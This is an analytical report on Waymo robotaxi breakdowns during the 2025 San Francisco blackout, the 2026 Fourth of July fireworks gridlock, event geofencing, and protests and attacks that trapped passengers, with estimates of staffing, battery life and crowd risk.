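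SFMTA counts 31 calls to the hotline between about 3 and 8 pm, lasting two hours and 36 minutes in total. One employee was on the line for 53 minutes, most of it on hold, according to the city's filing. News reports, including KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, describe all 53 minutes as time on hold. The other 30 calls averaged about three and a half minutes. That would be tolerable for an ordinary customer, but less so for dispatchers, who were handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly.

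The hotline had also failed on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. State law has since limited the wait to reach a human on such lines to 30 seconds.

More remote agents would not have shortened the wait for a roadside crew. In a hypothetical case, ten crews that each need 45 minutes to reach and move a car would take more than four and a half hours to retrieve 62 cars. Cars waiting to be retrieved also add to the traffic that slows the crews.

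### Three readings of the failure

Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon, called the episode an "operational management failure" in Fortune. He said that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, but that Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once and should have suspended service as soon as they started having trouble.

The arithmetic above supports Koopman on the shortage of capacity, but management and software are harder to separate than that phrase suggests. Waymo's engineers wrote the rule that made a car wait for confirmation, and the delay it caused depended on how many agents were free. The rule suited a small fleet. As the fleet grew, Waymo needed either to change the rule or to add agents, and it concedes this when it says it is now refining the protocols "to match our current scale".

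Suspending service earlier would have had drawbacks too. One resident who spoke to Fortune needed a car to the airport because the power cut had closed the train station. Most power cuts also affect far fewer people, and pausing a whole fleet for every small one would make the service unreliable. By 3 pm, however, Waymo had lost power at some of its own sites, which is good evidence of a large outage. Barmann (2026) reports in *Monday Morning Headlines* that Waymo paused all its San Francisco service in November 2026 before a series of storms arrived.

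Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and make sure companies have backup for a catastrophic failure, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Backup agents with the right certification and a working network would shorten the queue for advice, but they would not have helped with the roughly 60 cars that people had to move by hand. Such a rule would therefore need to cover roadside crews as well.

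Cummings and Koopman both favour extra permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size. A large outage makes many vehicles fail at once, so the disruption in the worst case grows with the fleet. Koopman told Insurance Journal that after such a response to a blackout, regulators would be "derelict" not to demand proof that a company can handle an earthquake.

Soon after the event, Bryant Walker Smith offered several possible explanations, which he labelled speculation. One was that the power cut had taken down all wireless communications, so the cars could not receive any help. Waymo later said that the requests arrived and the answers came late, which makes this less likely to be the main cause, though Axios reported that the outage did knock out mobile networks. Another possibility is that the cars rejected the agents' suggestions, and Waymo has published nothing that would rule this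 out.

Smith also suspected poor triage, meaning the way a company ranks, assigns and reassigns requests when it has more than it can answer. One resident told Fortune that five Waymos were crowding the junction outside the building. If five cars were waiting in a single line and agents answered them in order of arrival, the front car would get the first answer. If the gap in traffic closed before it could move, its new request would go to the back of the queue. The next four answers would go to the cars stuck behind it, so the agents would have given five answers without any car crossing. Software that treated the five cars as one line would move the front car's new request to the top of the queue.

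According to SFCTA, Waymo told the city's supervisors in March that it had created a kind of triage system for operational problems. This gives some support to Smith's suspicion, although Waymo did not say whether the system ranks the cars' requests or the calls to the hotline.

Smith also says that a car which pauses in a live lane to wait for help, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3 on SAE's scale of driving automation. A level 3 system may depend on a person to take over, while a level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition without human help. The blackout was a fairly good test of this, because human drivers at the same junctions kept moving and had to swerve round the Waymos. Where that happened, the Waymos were held up by their need for an answer, not by the state of the road.

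### Staffing and delay across seven companies

In a 2026 inquiry, Senator Markey questioned seven companies about remote assistance: May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo, Zoox and Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks. Of these, only Waymo uses agents outside the United States. About half of its 70 agents work in the Philippines and hold local driving licences, and the rest work in Arizona and Michigan.

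At the supervisors' hearing in March, Bilal Mahmood asked how Waymo could justify relying on agents in the Philippines during an emergency in San Francisco. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, replied that the agents' location "had no implications" for the outage. Jain was almost certainly right as far as transmission time is concerned. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad, both tiny fractions of the two minutes that define a stoppage event. But location may still have mattered. The senior team that deals with police and towing works entirely in the United States, so the half of the pool based abroad could not do that job.

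The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that one-way delays averaged 100 to 140 milliseconds at May Mobility and 200 at Nuro. At Motional, data took 300 milliseconds to travel from car to agent and 80 to travel back. Worst-case delays were 500 milliseconds at May Mobility and 333 at Zoox. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Delays matter most when a person steers remotely, and the office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote steering dangerous. It found no standard for remote advice. These figures exclude the time a request waits for a free agent, and that wait was the problem in San Francisco.

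Speeding up the agents' answers could lead to more mistakes. According to the office, federal investigators found that a Waymo car had passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from an agent. An agent with hundreds of cars waiting has a strong reason to answer quickly, and less time to notice details such as a stop sign.

Two of the companies' letters describe ways to limit the queue. Zoox says it monitors how busy its agents are and will offer fewer robotaxis, call in more agents or move work to another centre if necessary. Offering fewer robotaxis reduces the demand for help, although cars already on the road still have to get back. Aurora says a truck whose request goes unanswered should carry out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the motorway. With a similar time limit, a Waymo waiting at a dark junction could have pulled over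 to the kerb, provided it had not yet entered the junction and could find a space.

Past demand may be a poor guide to how many remote agents a company needs. At Motional, about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 6%, because the software had learned to get around them. If easy questions disappear first, the remaining ones will tend to take longer, and a staffing plan based on old handling times will provide too few agents.

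Markey asked NHTSA to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), and announced a bill. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey says the bill includes reporting requirements and standards for remote agents' location, transmission delay and qualifications. The office does not list a minimum number of agents for events like the power cut, a requirement that would be closer to what Cummings asked for.

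### Waymo's fixes and the argument over a rule

By the end of January, Waymo had set up internal alerts that go off when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase. It could also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there expect dark signals and ask for fewer confirmations. The company later told the supervisors that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but it would not say how many people it had added. It had also given its hotline staff more training.

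Marking the region deals directly with the confirmation rule and is probably the most useful of these changes. The alert is harder to judge because it responds to requests that have already arrived. It might have gone off soon after noon on 20 December, leaving hours to prepare, or only during the 5 pm surge, depending on how many requests the first dark signals produced. Neither measure helps much when a crowd or a closed road stops the cars while the traffic lights still work, as happened after the Fourth of July fireworks seven months later.

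In its filing, Waymo told the utilities commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the rulemaking needed to address. It argued that its cars had handled the vast majority of dark signals correctly and that it had already found ways to prevent a repeat. But the fixes are voluntary, and outsiders cannot check how well they would work in a bigger emergency. The fleet has also become busier, with about 51,000 rides a day in California in September 2026, its highest monthly figure so far (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

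SFMTA asked for enforceable duties instead. Companies would have to write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, consult local agencies about them, share stoppage data on request and take part in exercises. The city wants these duties to be compulsory because, in its view, companies cooperate best while a permit decision is pending. Smith points out that a federal advisory committee had already recommended "break-the-glass plans for emergencies" in late 2024, a year before the blackout.

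The California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a September proposal, covers exemptions, permit reinstatement, disclosure of operating conditions, airports and purpose-built vehicles. It has no heading for blackouts, stoppages or emergency plans, but the wider proceeding remains open.

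## The Fourth of July fireworks in San Francisco in 2026 and the street closures that followed

A traffic jam around the San Francisco fireworks on 4 July 2026 trapped dozens of robotaxis, along with buses and many private cars. The mayor, Uber and Waymo each explained the jam differently.

### The crowd and the buses

On 30 June, SFMTA (2026) warned of heavy traffic and crowded buses, but the city expected far fewer people than came. Stephen Sherrill, the city supervisor for the Marina, next to the Presidio, said in September that attendance at several recent events had been "nearly 50% off" the forecast, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco officials review Fleet Week plans to avoid crowd, traffic problems* (2026). The fireworks drew more than 100,000 people, according to the mayor's office. If Sherrill's figure holds for them, the city had expected between 50,000 and 70,000,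 depending on whether the percentage is of the actual crowd or of the forecast.

KQED's *SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown* (2026) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie had encouraged people to walk, cycle, or use public transport or ride-hailing. SFMTA's shuttles from Market Street to the Marina were the first to fail, getting stuck in traffic on the way to the show. At 8.46 pm, about half an hour before the show began, the agency posted that people still queuing downtown might miss the fireworks and should consider other transport, including "taxis & rideshare". The Voice of San Francisco reprints the post, along with a second one that gave similar advice for the journey home. The agency was recommending more cars, some of them probably Waymos, when traffic was already delaying its buses.

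One passenger told KQED that a bus took 45 minutes to travel less than a block after the show. SFMTA apologised two days later. Its streets director, Viktoriya Wise, said that the transport system "simply could not handle the volume of people" and that public transport near the bridge is weaker than it is downtown. Streetsblog SF's opinion piece *Lack of Good Transit Is the Real Culprit* (2026) describes people who gave up on the shuttles and walked miles to a station, but found that the trains had stopped for the night.

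### Where the robotaxis got stuck

Waymo declined to tell KQED how many of its cars had trouble or how many its staff had to move by hand, so the available counts come from witnesses. According to the caption of a KQED photograph, more than 30 Waymos were stuck in the only parking area for the show. A man who filmed the traffic told ABC7 San Francisco that about 20 got stuck. *Waymo robotaxis disabled and towed during San Francisco's July 4 gridlock* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that more than a dozen appeared to be disabled on Presidio streets. A long line of them blocked Edie Road, which leads to a roundabout, according to *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026).

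These counts may overlap, so they can't be reliably added together. They also mix different kinds of harm, since a car stuck in a car park takes up a space, while a line of cars can close a connecting road. KTVU reported that police had confirmed at least one autonomous vehicle was blocking traffic.

Waymo blamed severe congestion, the number of travellers and unplanned road closures, according to The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). Many human drivers were stuck too, some of them still in the Marina after 1.30 am. But Bilal Mahmood, a city supervisor who walked home through the jam, told KQED that the Waymos "weren't moving themselves". Rose Peterson, a Waymo passenger, described a row of Waymos without "a single normal car" among them.

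A row of only Waymos is odd, because a general jam should contain a mix of cars. Waymo's routing software may have sent them all down the same road, or human drivers may have turned round and left. The bus passenger who spoke to KQED said that with nobody directing traffic, drivers had to be "sneaky" to get through, which caused more traffic. This suggests another difference between human drivers and Waymos, because a car that waits for someone to give way may wait a very long time at such a junction.

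Philip Koopman told ABC7 San Francisco that Waymo had too few remote assistants to free 100 stuck cars at once, and that a car without communications could not get their help. The loss of phone service seems the more serious problem. If Waymo's 70 agents had no other work and each request took two minutes, they could answer requests from 100 cars within four minutes. But agents who suggest a path cannot clear it, so cars that were still blocked would soon send new requests.

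### How a parked robotaxi runs flat

Many of the cars drove away once the traffic cleared, Waymo told KQED, while others ran out of charge as they idled and needed a tow. Some readers of Barmann's site, SFist, had argued that electric cars do not go flat so easily. A robotaxi uses more power at a standstill than an ordinary electric car, because its computers and sensors keep running. If *E* is the battery's capacity, *f* the fraction of charge left and *P* the power the stationary car draws, it lasts for

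$$t = \frac{fE}{P}.$$

Alvarez reports that many of the disabled cars were Jaguar I-PACEs, which have about 85 kWh of usable battery capacity. If a stationary car draws 3 kW, 10% of its charge (8.5 kWh) would last two hours and 50 minutes. A car that got stuck at 9 pm with that much charge would run out just before midnight.

A car stuck from 9 pm to 1.30 am would need about 16% charge to stay powered while stationary, or 11% if it draws 2 kW and 21% if it draws 4 kW. These charge levels are not unusual for a taxi at the end of a busy day, so Waymo's explanation is plausible.

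A car with a dead battery does more harm than one waiting in traffic because it stays put when the road ahead clears, and a tow truck has to get through the same jam to reach it. If the car is in an active lane, it counts as a vehicle immobilization under California's rules. Operators can easily prevent this for an event with a published date. Waiting for six hours at 3 kW uses about 21% of the battery, so requiring at least 30% charge to enter the area would leave each car enough to drive back to a depot.

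### Two cars and two fireworks

Fireworks in the road caused separate problems for at least two Waymos. Peterson's Waymo drove over a lit firework with passengers aboard but did not catch fire. An empty Waymo burned on Connecticut Street, several miles from the Presidio. ABC7 San Francisco describes two cars and reports no injuries in either case, whereas The Next Web's opening lines describe a single car that drove over a firework and caught fire.

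Peterson's car kept going when it should have stopped, the opposite of the Presidio cars' mistake. Software that stopped for anything smoking or sparking might have prevented this, but it would probably also have left more cars standing in the road, because people were letting off fireworks in the streets. San Francisco's fire crews took more than 500 calls that night.

### Three accounts of the same jam

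Uber, which competes with Waymo for riders, emailed the city's supervisors to blame stalled Waymos for obstructing key roads. It said that as of 9 pm, 66% of its drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 miles an hour or less, Uber's own threshold for gridlock. The show had not yet started, so the figure is good evidence that the roads were overloaded before the crowd began to leave. But it does not show who overloaded them, and Uber's drivers were part of the traffic too.

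Uber also called the gridlock twice as bad as on the Saturday of Fleet Week, the city's annual naval festival and air show, in October 2025. According to ABC7 San Francisco, a federal government shutdown led to the event's cancellation that year. If so, Uber was comparing the gridlock with an unusually quiet Fleet Week, and the ratio means little. Danielle Lam, Uber's head of local policy in California, wrote, more convincingly, that a few obstructions can affect a whole network when there are few ways in and out.

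Lurie blamed Waymo in a letter to California's transportation secretary, quoted in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). He wrote that the cars struggled with traffic and pedestrians even before the show, and that by the end of it they were blocking travel lanes, "ultimately bringing traffic to a standstill" and trapping shuttle buses. But SFMTA's post at 8.46 pm shows that the buses were already badly delayed. Lurie also had a reason to blame Waymo, since the city had misjudged the crowd and he had recommended ride-hailing. However, he had long championed autonomous vehicles in San Francisco, which makes his criticism somewhat more credible.

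Lurie wrote in the letter that "reports indicated" the controls meant to let public safety staff override a car "did not work as designed", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). This is the most worrying claim in the letter because, if it is right, police may have been unable to move cars they could otherwise have driven aside. In the quoted passage, Lurie does not say how many cars this affected, or whether any of them had simply run out of charge.

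A hypothetical example shows how the causes could combine. Suppose 30,000 people leave by car, 2.5 to a car, on four lanes that each carry 600 cars an hour. The 12,000 cars take five hours to clear. The city might have planned for half as many cars, which would take two and a half hours. If stalled robotaxis then close one of the four lanes, clearing all 12,000 cars takes six hours and 40 minutes. In this example, underestimating the crowd adds more delay than the robotaxis do. The robotaxis matter more for anyone whose only way out is the blocked lane, which may have been true of drivers behind the Waymos on Edie Road.

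Rafael Mandelman, the president of the Board of Supervisors, wants the state to consider banning robotaxis from major events, but he called them only one part of a "stew of bad things". That seems about right, though nobody has published the data needed to say how large a part. *SFMTA Apologizes as Supervisors Call For Hearing* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Mahmood sent city departments a letter of inquiry and that SFMTA promised the results of its own review within a month. ABC7 San Francisco's report on the supervisors' hearing of 3 September gives no count of stalled cars and no timeline. To separate the causes, investigators would need to know when and where each Waymo stopped and whether the road ahead of the first car in each line was clear.

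### How an event geofence works

At the hearing, Sherrill said that planning for geofences "didn't happen for July Fourth". A geofence is an area on a digital map that a company tells its vehicles to stay out of or leave. City staff usually start with the planned street closures and add the streets where they expect crowds. In San Francisco, limits on Waymo at an event also need the company's agreement, according to ABC7 San Francisco.

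The company enters the boundary in its fleet software with a start and end time, and sends it to the cars and the booking system. Route planning then treats the streets inside as closed. The app rejects trips that start or end there, or moves the pick-up or drop-off point to the edge. The company should do all this well before the event, since a car that has lost its mobile connection cannot receive a new boundary.

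Cars already inside the geofenced zone need separate instructions. A simple ban on driving there could make them stop in place, so the software has to let them finish or shorten their trips and leave by a permitted route. The geofence should take effect before the crowd arrives, rather than when the fireworks end, because cars can't get out once people fill the exits.

Street closures move the demand for rides to the edge of the closed area. Suppose 1,000 groups want a robotaxi in the two hours after a show, and each pick-up occupies a kerb space for three minutes. On average, 25 cars will be loading at any moment. If the street at the edge has only ten free spaces, the other cars must wait in the lane or circle the block, and the closure will have moved the jam only a few streets. The city can reduce this congestion by spreading pick-up points along several streets and reserving kerb space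 at each.

A wide boundary also leaves some people without a ride, including people who live or work inside it and may have no interest in the event. Bryant Walker Smith told ABC7 San Francisco that keeping autonomous vehicles away from major events might work in the short term but not permanently, because a janitor still has to get home at night and an emergency-room technician still has to reach the hospital.

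### Fleet Week and Outside Lands

San Francisco geofenced Fleet Week for the first time in October 2026. KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?* reports that the restrictions applied to Waymo and Zoox and covered much of the Marina, the Embarcadero waterfront and the entire Presidio. Wise said the restrictions drew on "lessons learned" from July.

KQED says the city restricted the companies from operating in the area, but Barmann (2026), in *Tuesday Morning Topline*, describes a ban on pick-ups and drop-offs north of Lombard Street in the Marina and north of Francisco Street near Fisherman's Wharf, with much of the Embarcadero off limits. If only pick-ups and drop-offs were banned in the Marina, a Waymo could still have driven through the district and got stuck there. A ban on entry would have prevented that but put more traffic on surrounding streets.

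How well the geofence worked is unknown. KQED's report dates from 9 October, the first of the three days, and no count of stalled cars or of waits at the boundary has emerged since. Even a quiet weekend would be weak evidence that the geofence worked, because Fleet Week is an easier event to manage. The air show ran from noon to 4 pm, according to SFMTA's *Fleet Week* (2026), so the crowd went home in daylight. Julie Kirschbaum, the agency's director, told the supervisors that people can watch from a wide area, that the event repeats over three days and that the city has decades of experience with it. SFMTA also added buses. The event's director said that in its 45 years it had not had many of the problems seen elsewhere, but there were no robotaxis for most of that time.

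The city had used geofencing before. SFMTA told KQED that it is common for other large events, such as the Outside Lands festival in Golden Gate Park. Waymo also planned to send fewer cars downtown during the APEC summit to respect its security zones, according to KTVU's *Waymo to cut back on downtown vehicles during APEC summit*. The method was therefore available for the Fourth of July, but the city lacked practice at that site because this was only the third time fireworks had launched from the bridge.

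Setting a boundary for Outside Lands is easier because the festival returns to the same park, so planners can reuse and correct an old one. But a boundary around the park would not have covered North Beach, where the Cruise jam happened in 2023. Planners also have to account for the places people go after an event.

### The street market in Denver

A geofence works only if someone has entered the closure in the map at the right time. On Sunday 20 September 2026, a Waymo drove into the South Pearl Street Farmers Market in Denver at about 8.40 am, while vendors were setting up and 20 minutes before the market opened. Workers tried to stop the car and clear its path. Nobody was hurt, according to TechSpot's *A driverless Waymo car wandered into a farmers market* (2026).

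According to Shari Wilkins, the assistant manager, the car entered the market despite barricades and signs. The manager, Nicole Jarman, said that workers had moved the barricades to let vendors' vehicles through and that the Waymo followed them in. Waymo said the car was already heading for a destination on South Pearl Street when setup began, and that its system recognised the situation and drove the car out of the market.

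All three accounts could be true. The barricades may have been up with a gap in them, and the car may have started its trip before anyone put them out. Waymo's account explains why the car was going to that street but not why it drove through the gap. A human driver who sees signs and a line of vans full of vegetables will usually understand that the gap is for the vans, but the Waymo seems to have treated it as an open road.

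A geofence timed to the market's opening at 9 am would also have failed, because the first vendors arrived before then. Market staff could give the company their setup times in advance, but they would still need a way to deal with a car that entered anyway. Jarman said the city would ask Waymo what workers should do if it happened again, so workers evidently had no agreed procedure. During an event as large as the fireworks, police may close a street at a few minutes' notice, and someone then has to notify every fleet over a crowded mobile network.

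### The events that went well

Waymo answers its critics by listing big events that it says went well. It named the World Cup matches and NBA All-Star Weekend to KQED, and a statement quoted in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) adds the 2026 Super Bowl and Fan Fest. The statement does not define success or give the number of rides, stops or retrieved cars. The best support for Waymo's claim is indirect. People filmed the July stalls from many angles and posted the videos within hours, so dozens of stranded cars at a Super Bowl would probably have made the news too, though smaller failures might not have.

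The list also includes the World Cup matches and the Super Bowl, which took place at a stadium in Santa Clara, some 40 miles south of San Francisco. A stadium sells a fixed number of tickets, so planners know the size of the crowd. It also has car parks and marked pick-up areas that they can test at one match and improve for the next. The bridge fireworks had no tickets or gates, and the crowd forecast was badly wrong. Success at the stadium is good evidence that Waymo can serve a large crowd when others have organised the surrounding streets, but much weaker evidence that it can serve a crowd too large for the plan.

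Even if the events were comparable, there are few of them. Counting the six World Cup matches in Santa Clara separately, the Super Bowl and the All-Star Weekend bring the total to eight. If each event had an independent chance *p* of a serious breakdown, the chance of eight successes in a row would be

$$(1-p)^8.$$

If each event has the same independent probability *p* of a breakdown, the chance of a clean record at all eight stays above 5% for any *p* up to about 0.31, so a clean record would still be compatible with a breakdown at nearly one event in three.

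Earlier in 2026, a Formula 1 street exhibition drew an open-air crowd to the Marina, and Sherrill cited both it and the fireworks as reasons for the September hearing. Waymo's stoppage records from the day of the exhibition would be a much closer comparison to the fireworks than those from a match in Santa Clara, but the exhibition is not on the company's list.

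## Protests and hostile crowds

People leaving the Golden Gate fireworks wanted the stranded robotaxis out of their way. Thirteen months earlier, some people in a Los Angeles crowd had deliberately destroyed robotaxis.

### Los Angeles and Chinatown

On Sunday 8 June 2025, thousands of people in Los Angeles protested after President Trump sent in the National Guard (Dearen, Ding and Offenhartz, 2025). The protests had begun over federal immigration raids. Police used tear gas and rubber bullets, and some people in the crowd vandalised a group of Waymo cars and set them on fire.

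CBS News' *Waymo suspends car service in downtown Los Angeles* (2025) describes the charred remains of five cars. *At least 6 Waymo autonomous vehicles have been vandalized amid anti-ICE protests* (Mathews, 2025) cites a Waymo representative who said the violence had damaged at least six. Gioino wrote a year later that demonstrators "torched" at least six, probably merging the counts of burned and damaged cars. The passengers had already got out, and no riders or employees were hurt. Police warned people to keep away because burning lithium-ion batteries release toxic gases, including hydrogen fluoride.

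How the cars came to be there is disputed. Gitlin (2025) wrote in *Protesters summon, burn Waymo robotaxis in Los Angeles after ICE raids* that protesters had summoned them. Wccftech made the same claim in *LA Protesters Just Destroyed Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars* (2025), then withdrew it as an error. Waymo said the cars were downtown to serve passengers, according to NBC News' *Why Waymo cars became sitting ducks during the L.A. protests*. This doesn't quite rule out a summons, because the booking system would treat a protester like any other passenger. The answer matters for prevention, because refusing pick-ups near a protest would keep away only cars summoned there.

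Waymo removed its cars from downtown Los Angeles with guidance from the city's police, according to Carrier Management (2025). It stopped downtown service on Monday 9 June but kept operating in the rest of the city. CBS News' *Waymo expands car service suspension ahead of weekend protests in LA* (2025) reports that by Friday the company had paused service throughout the city ahead of the weekend's "No Kings" protests against Trump. Audacy reported that Saturday's suspension would extend to San Francisco, Austin, Atlanta and Phoenix.

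The protests were under way by Saturday, when Trump ordered in the National Guard, so the company had at least a day's warning before the fires. That was enough time to set up a geofence. But most protests end without anyone burning a car, and a company that withdrew from every protest would often leave whole districts without service.

Waymo also knew by then that a crowd could attack one of its cars. Just before 9 pm on 10 February 2024, during Lunar New Year celebrations in San Francisco's Chinatown, a crowd surrounded a Waymo, broke its windows and set it on fire (Mollman, 2024, *Videos show San Francisco crowd destroying Waymo robotaxi*). The car was empty and nobody was hurt. Onlookers cheered, according to Popular Science's *A crowd torched a Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco*, and police later charged a juvenile with starting the fire. The celebrations would have appeared on a list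 of festivals but not on a list of planned demonstrations.

### The yielding game

A car that always yields to people can get past them only if they let it. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Adam Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses what happens when pedestrians know that a car will yield. It uses the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. At a crossing, the pedestrian and the car each get through sooner if the other waits. If neither waits, the pedestrian has far more to lose.

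The pedestrian's choice can be written as a simple inequality. Suppose waiting costs the pedestrian *w* seconds, being hit would be as bad as losing *c* seconds, and the car fails to stop with probability *q*. Stepping out is worthwhile if

$$qc < w.$$

If waiting takes ten seconds and being hit is as bad as losing a million seconds, a pedestrian gains by stepping out only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below one in 100,000. A human driver may be drunk or looking at a phone, so the pedestrian usually waits. If the car is practically certain to stop, saving even one second is reason enough to step out.

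In Millard-Ball's model, the pedestrian gives way to a human driver but not to a self-driving car, according to UC Santa Cruz, where he then worked. He compared riding in such a car to driving down "a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children". He still expected the cars to be of some use in cities, telling The Register's *Self-driving cars doomed to be bullied by pedestrians* (2016) that some people would let them through and the cars would just be slower. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), he suggested that planners could fence pedestrians off from the road, or give them the streets and move drop-offs to the edge of the district.

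One proposed remedy is a car that doesn't always yield. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) programmed a small self-driving vehicle to choose repeatedly between full and half speed as someone approached its path. The vehicle became more likely to slow down as the two got closer, but there was always some chance it would continue at full speed, so the pedestrian could never be sure it would yield. For safety, it moved at only 0.2 metres a second, and a person on board held a cut-off switch.

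Twenty-seven people each made 20 crossings. The pedestrians won 57% of the contested encounters and the vehicle won 43%, so some uncertainty let the vehicle make progress. But the participants behaved as if a collision were only about as bad as losing three seconds. Soni and Fox suggest that the low speed, the cut-off switch and the discomfort of a near miss may explain this. The result is therefore a poor guide to how people would treat a full-sized car at normal speed.

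The safety operator had to make three emergency stops. The participants who caused them said they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without the switch. Millard-Ball's argument predicts this behavior from people who are sure a vehicle will stop.

### When the crowd wants the car to stay

In both versions of the game, the pedestrian wants to reach the other side. Even someone who takes advantage of a cautious car is out of its way within seconds, so waiting resolves almost every ordinary encounter. But waiting prolongs the encounter when someone wants to hold the car in place, because that person gains from every second it stands still. If they are sure the car will not move, only boredom and the risk of arrest give them a reason to leave.

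The Los Angeles protesters may have had such a motive. *Why Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Became a Target of Protesters in Los Angeles* (de Guzman and Sutherland, 2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that people vandalised the cars partly to obstruct traffic. Waymo told CBS News that it did not believe anyone had intentionally targeted its cars. Millard-Ball, by then at UCLA, told NBC News that people attack robotaxis as symbols of inequality and of the power of technology companies. Keeping cars away from protests should solve most of the problem if Waymo is right, but if Millard-Ball is right, people may attack them on ordinary streets too.

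A crowd also makes it more likely that someone present will want to hold the car. Suppose one person in 1,000 would do so, independently of the others. The chance that a group of *n* people includes at least one is

$$1-(0.999)^n.$$

One person standing in front of a driverless car can keep it from moving, however well everyone else behaves. If each person independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing this, the chance that at least one will is about 2% for 20 passers-by and 86% for a crowd of 2,000. The true chance in a crowd could be higher or lower, because people influence one another. Cheering may encourage someone who would have done nothing alone, while stewards at a well-run march may hold people back.

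One blocked car can also hold up others, which Cruise said happened in North Beach. In *Waymos stalled, confused as people climb, flip off from robotaxis in California*, Wang (2025) describes a late-night crowd in San Francisco's Marina cheering as men climbed on a Waymo. At one point, three Waymos were stalled there.

A small threat of not yielding, as in Soni and Fox's experiment, works on people who would rather let the car pass than risk being touched, but it would be a poor response to a hostile crowd. Someone angry with the car may take its advance as a provocation, and someone the crowd has pushed against the bumper may be unable to move. Robots also freeze among pedestrians who mean them no harm, but somebody there is usually willing to make room.

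### Passengers who cannot leave

The dilemma is worse when the car is carrying a passenger. If it creeps forward, it may injure someone, and if it stays, the passenger may be trapped while an attacker is outside.

On 9 May 2026, two men stopped a Waymo carrying Sherman Watson at Pierce and Lombard streets in the Marina, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* (2026). They smashed its windows while he sat in the front passenger seat. Remote support declined Watson's request to move the car. Barmann, summarising a San Francisco Chronicle account, reports that Watson was stuck for about ten minutes, could not sound the horn and thought his life was in danger. He reported a possible cut from the glass and later sought therapy.

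Doug Fulop and two other passengers had been trapped in a Waymo in San Francisco that January. A man punched the car's windows and shouted that he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot, according to The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026). Waymo's support line told them it would not direct the car away while someone stood nearby, and that they would be all right with the doors locked. After about six minutes, bystanders began cheering the man on, which distracted him. He moved away, and the car drove off. A police report supported Fulop's account.

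Waymo called the January attack a "rare occurrence" but gave no rate, and said its staff had stayed on the phone throughout. The company provided 15 million trips in 2025, so even one such attack per million trips would mean 15 a year. Fulop said he would avoid Waymo at night unless it changed the policy. Watson got the same refusal four months later, and Barmann wrote in July that Waymo had done little about the problem. Tesla and Zoox did not answer when NBC News asked in 2025 how they planned to avoid attacks on their cars.

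Some passengers, by contrast, see an advantage in having no driver. Anders Sorman-Nilsson told the newspaper that five men surrounded his Waymo in Los Angeles and demanded that he open up. He felt safe inside and thought a human driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet. The men left after about five minutes. Staying put with the doors locked works if the attackers give up before they break in, but neither the passenger nor the company can know in advance whether they will.

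A car that drove away from attackers would first have to recognise them. Suppose one in 1,000 people who block a robotaxi is threatening a passenger, and the software spots every attacker but also mistakes 1% of the others for attackers. About ten of every 11 people it flags would be harmless. Some might be protesters standing in the road with a sign, and a two-tonne car driving away from them could crush someone's foot even at walking pace.

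The Autopian asks whether the legal standards for self-defence can reasonably apply to a machine. A human driver who hits an attacker while escaping can tell a court that they were afraid and had only seconds to decide. A company that programs its cars to do the same has decided calmly and in advance for the whole fleet, so it could hardly claim that it acted in panic.

Handing the decision to a remote human has other problems. Philip Koopman told Gazetteer SF that an ordinary agent probably could not work out what was happening in the time the passenger had. In his view, a team of crisis specialists with full driving control might do better, but the industry is not ready to settle who would be responsible. Waymo says it has never used remote driving, so it would have to build the system as well as hire the team. Either kind of remote help would also depend on a mobile network, which may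 fail in a crowd.

In 2024, Waymo promised on its help page that roadside staff would reach a stopped car within a few minutes. They could drive a passenger onwards after a breakdown, but one employee could offer little protection against two attackers. A horn that passengers can use, or a direct line from the car to the police, would be easier to add than remote driving or software that infers people's intent. Neither would free the car, but either might bring help sooner.

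### Getting to and from a march

Protest is lawful, and protesters need transport like anyone else. When thousands of people protested in San Francisco's Mission District on the evening of 9 June 2025, Waymo limited its service there and in parts of the Financial District, the Civic Center area and South of Market. Zoox, which was still testing its cars, also kept them away from protest areas, according to Gazetteer SF's *The robotaxis are scared*.

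NBC News found that Waymo's app was still blocking trips to parts of the Mission on Friday, and had done so even during quiet morning hours. The app labelled some destinations "unreachable". Waymo said it was acting "out of an abundance of caution" and did not publish a map of the closed areas. Some people accused the company of "redlining", a term for the old practice of refusing home loans to mostly Black neighbourhoods.

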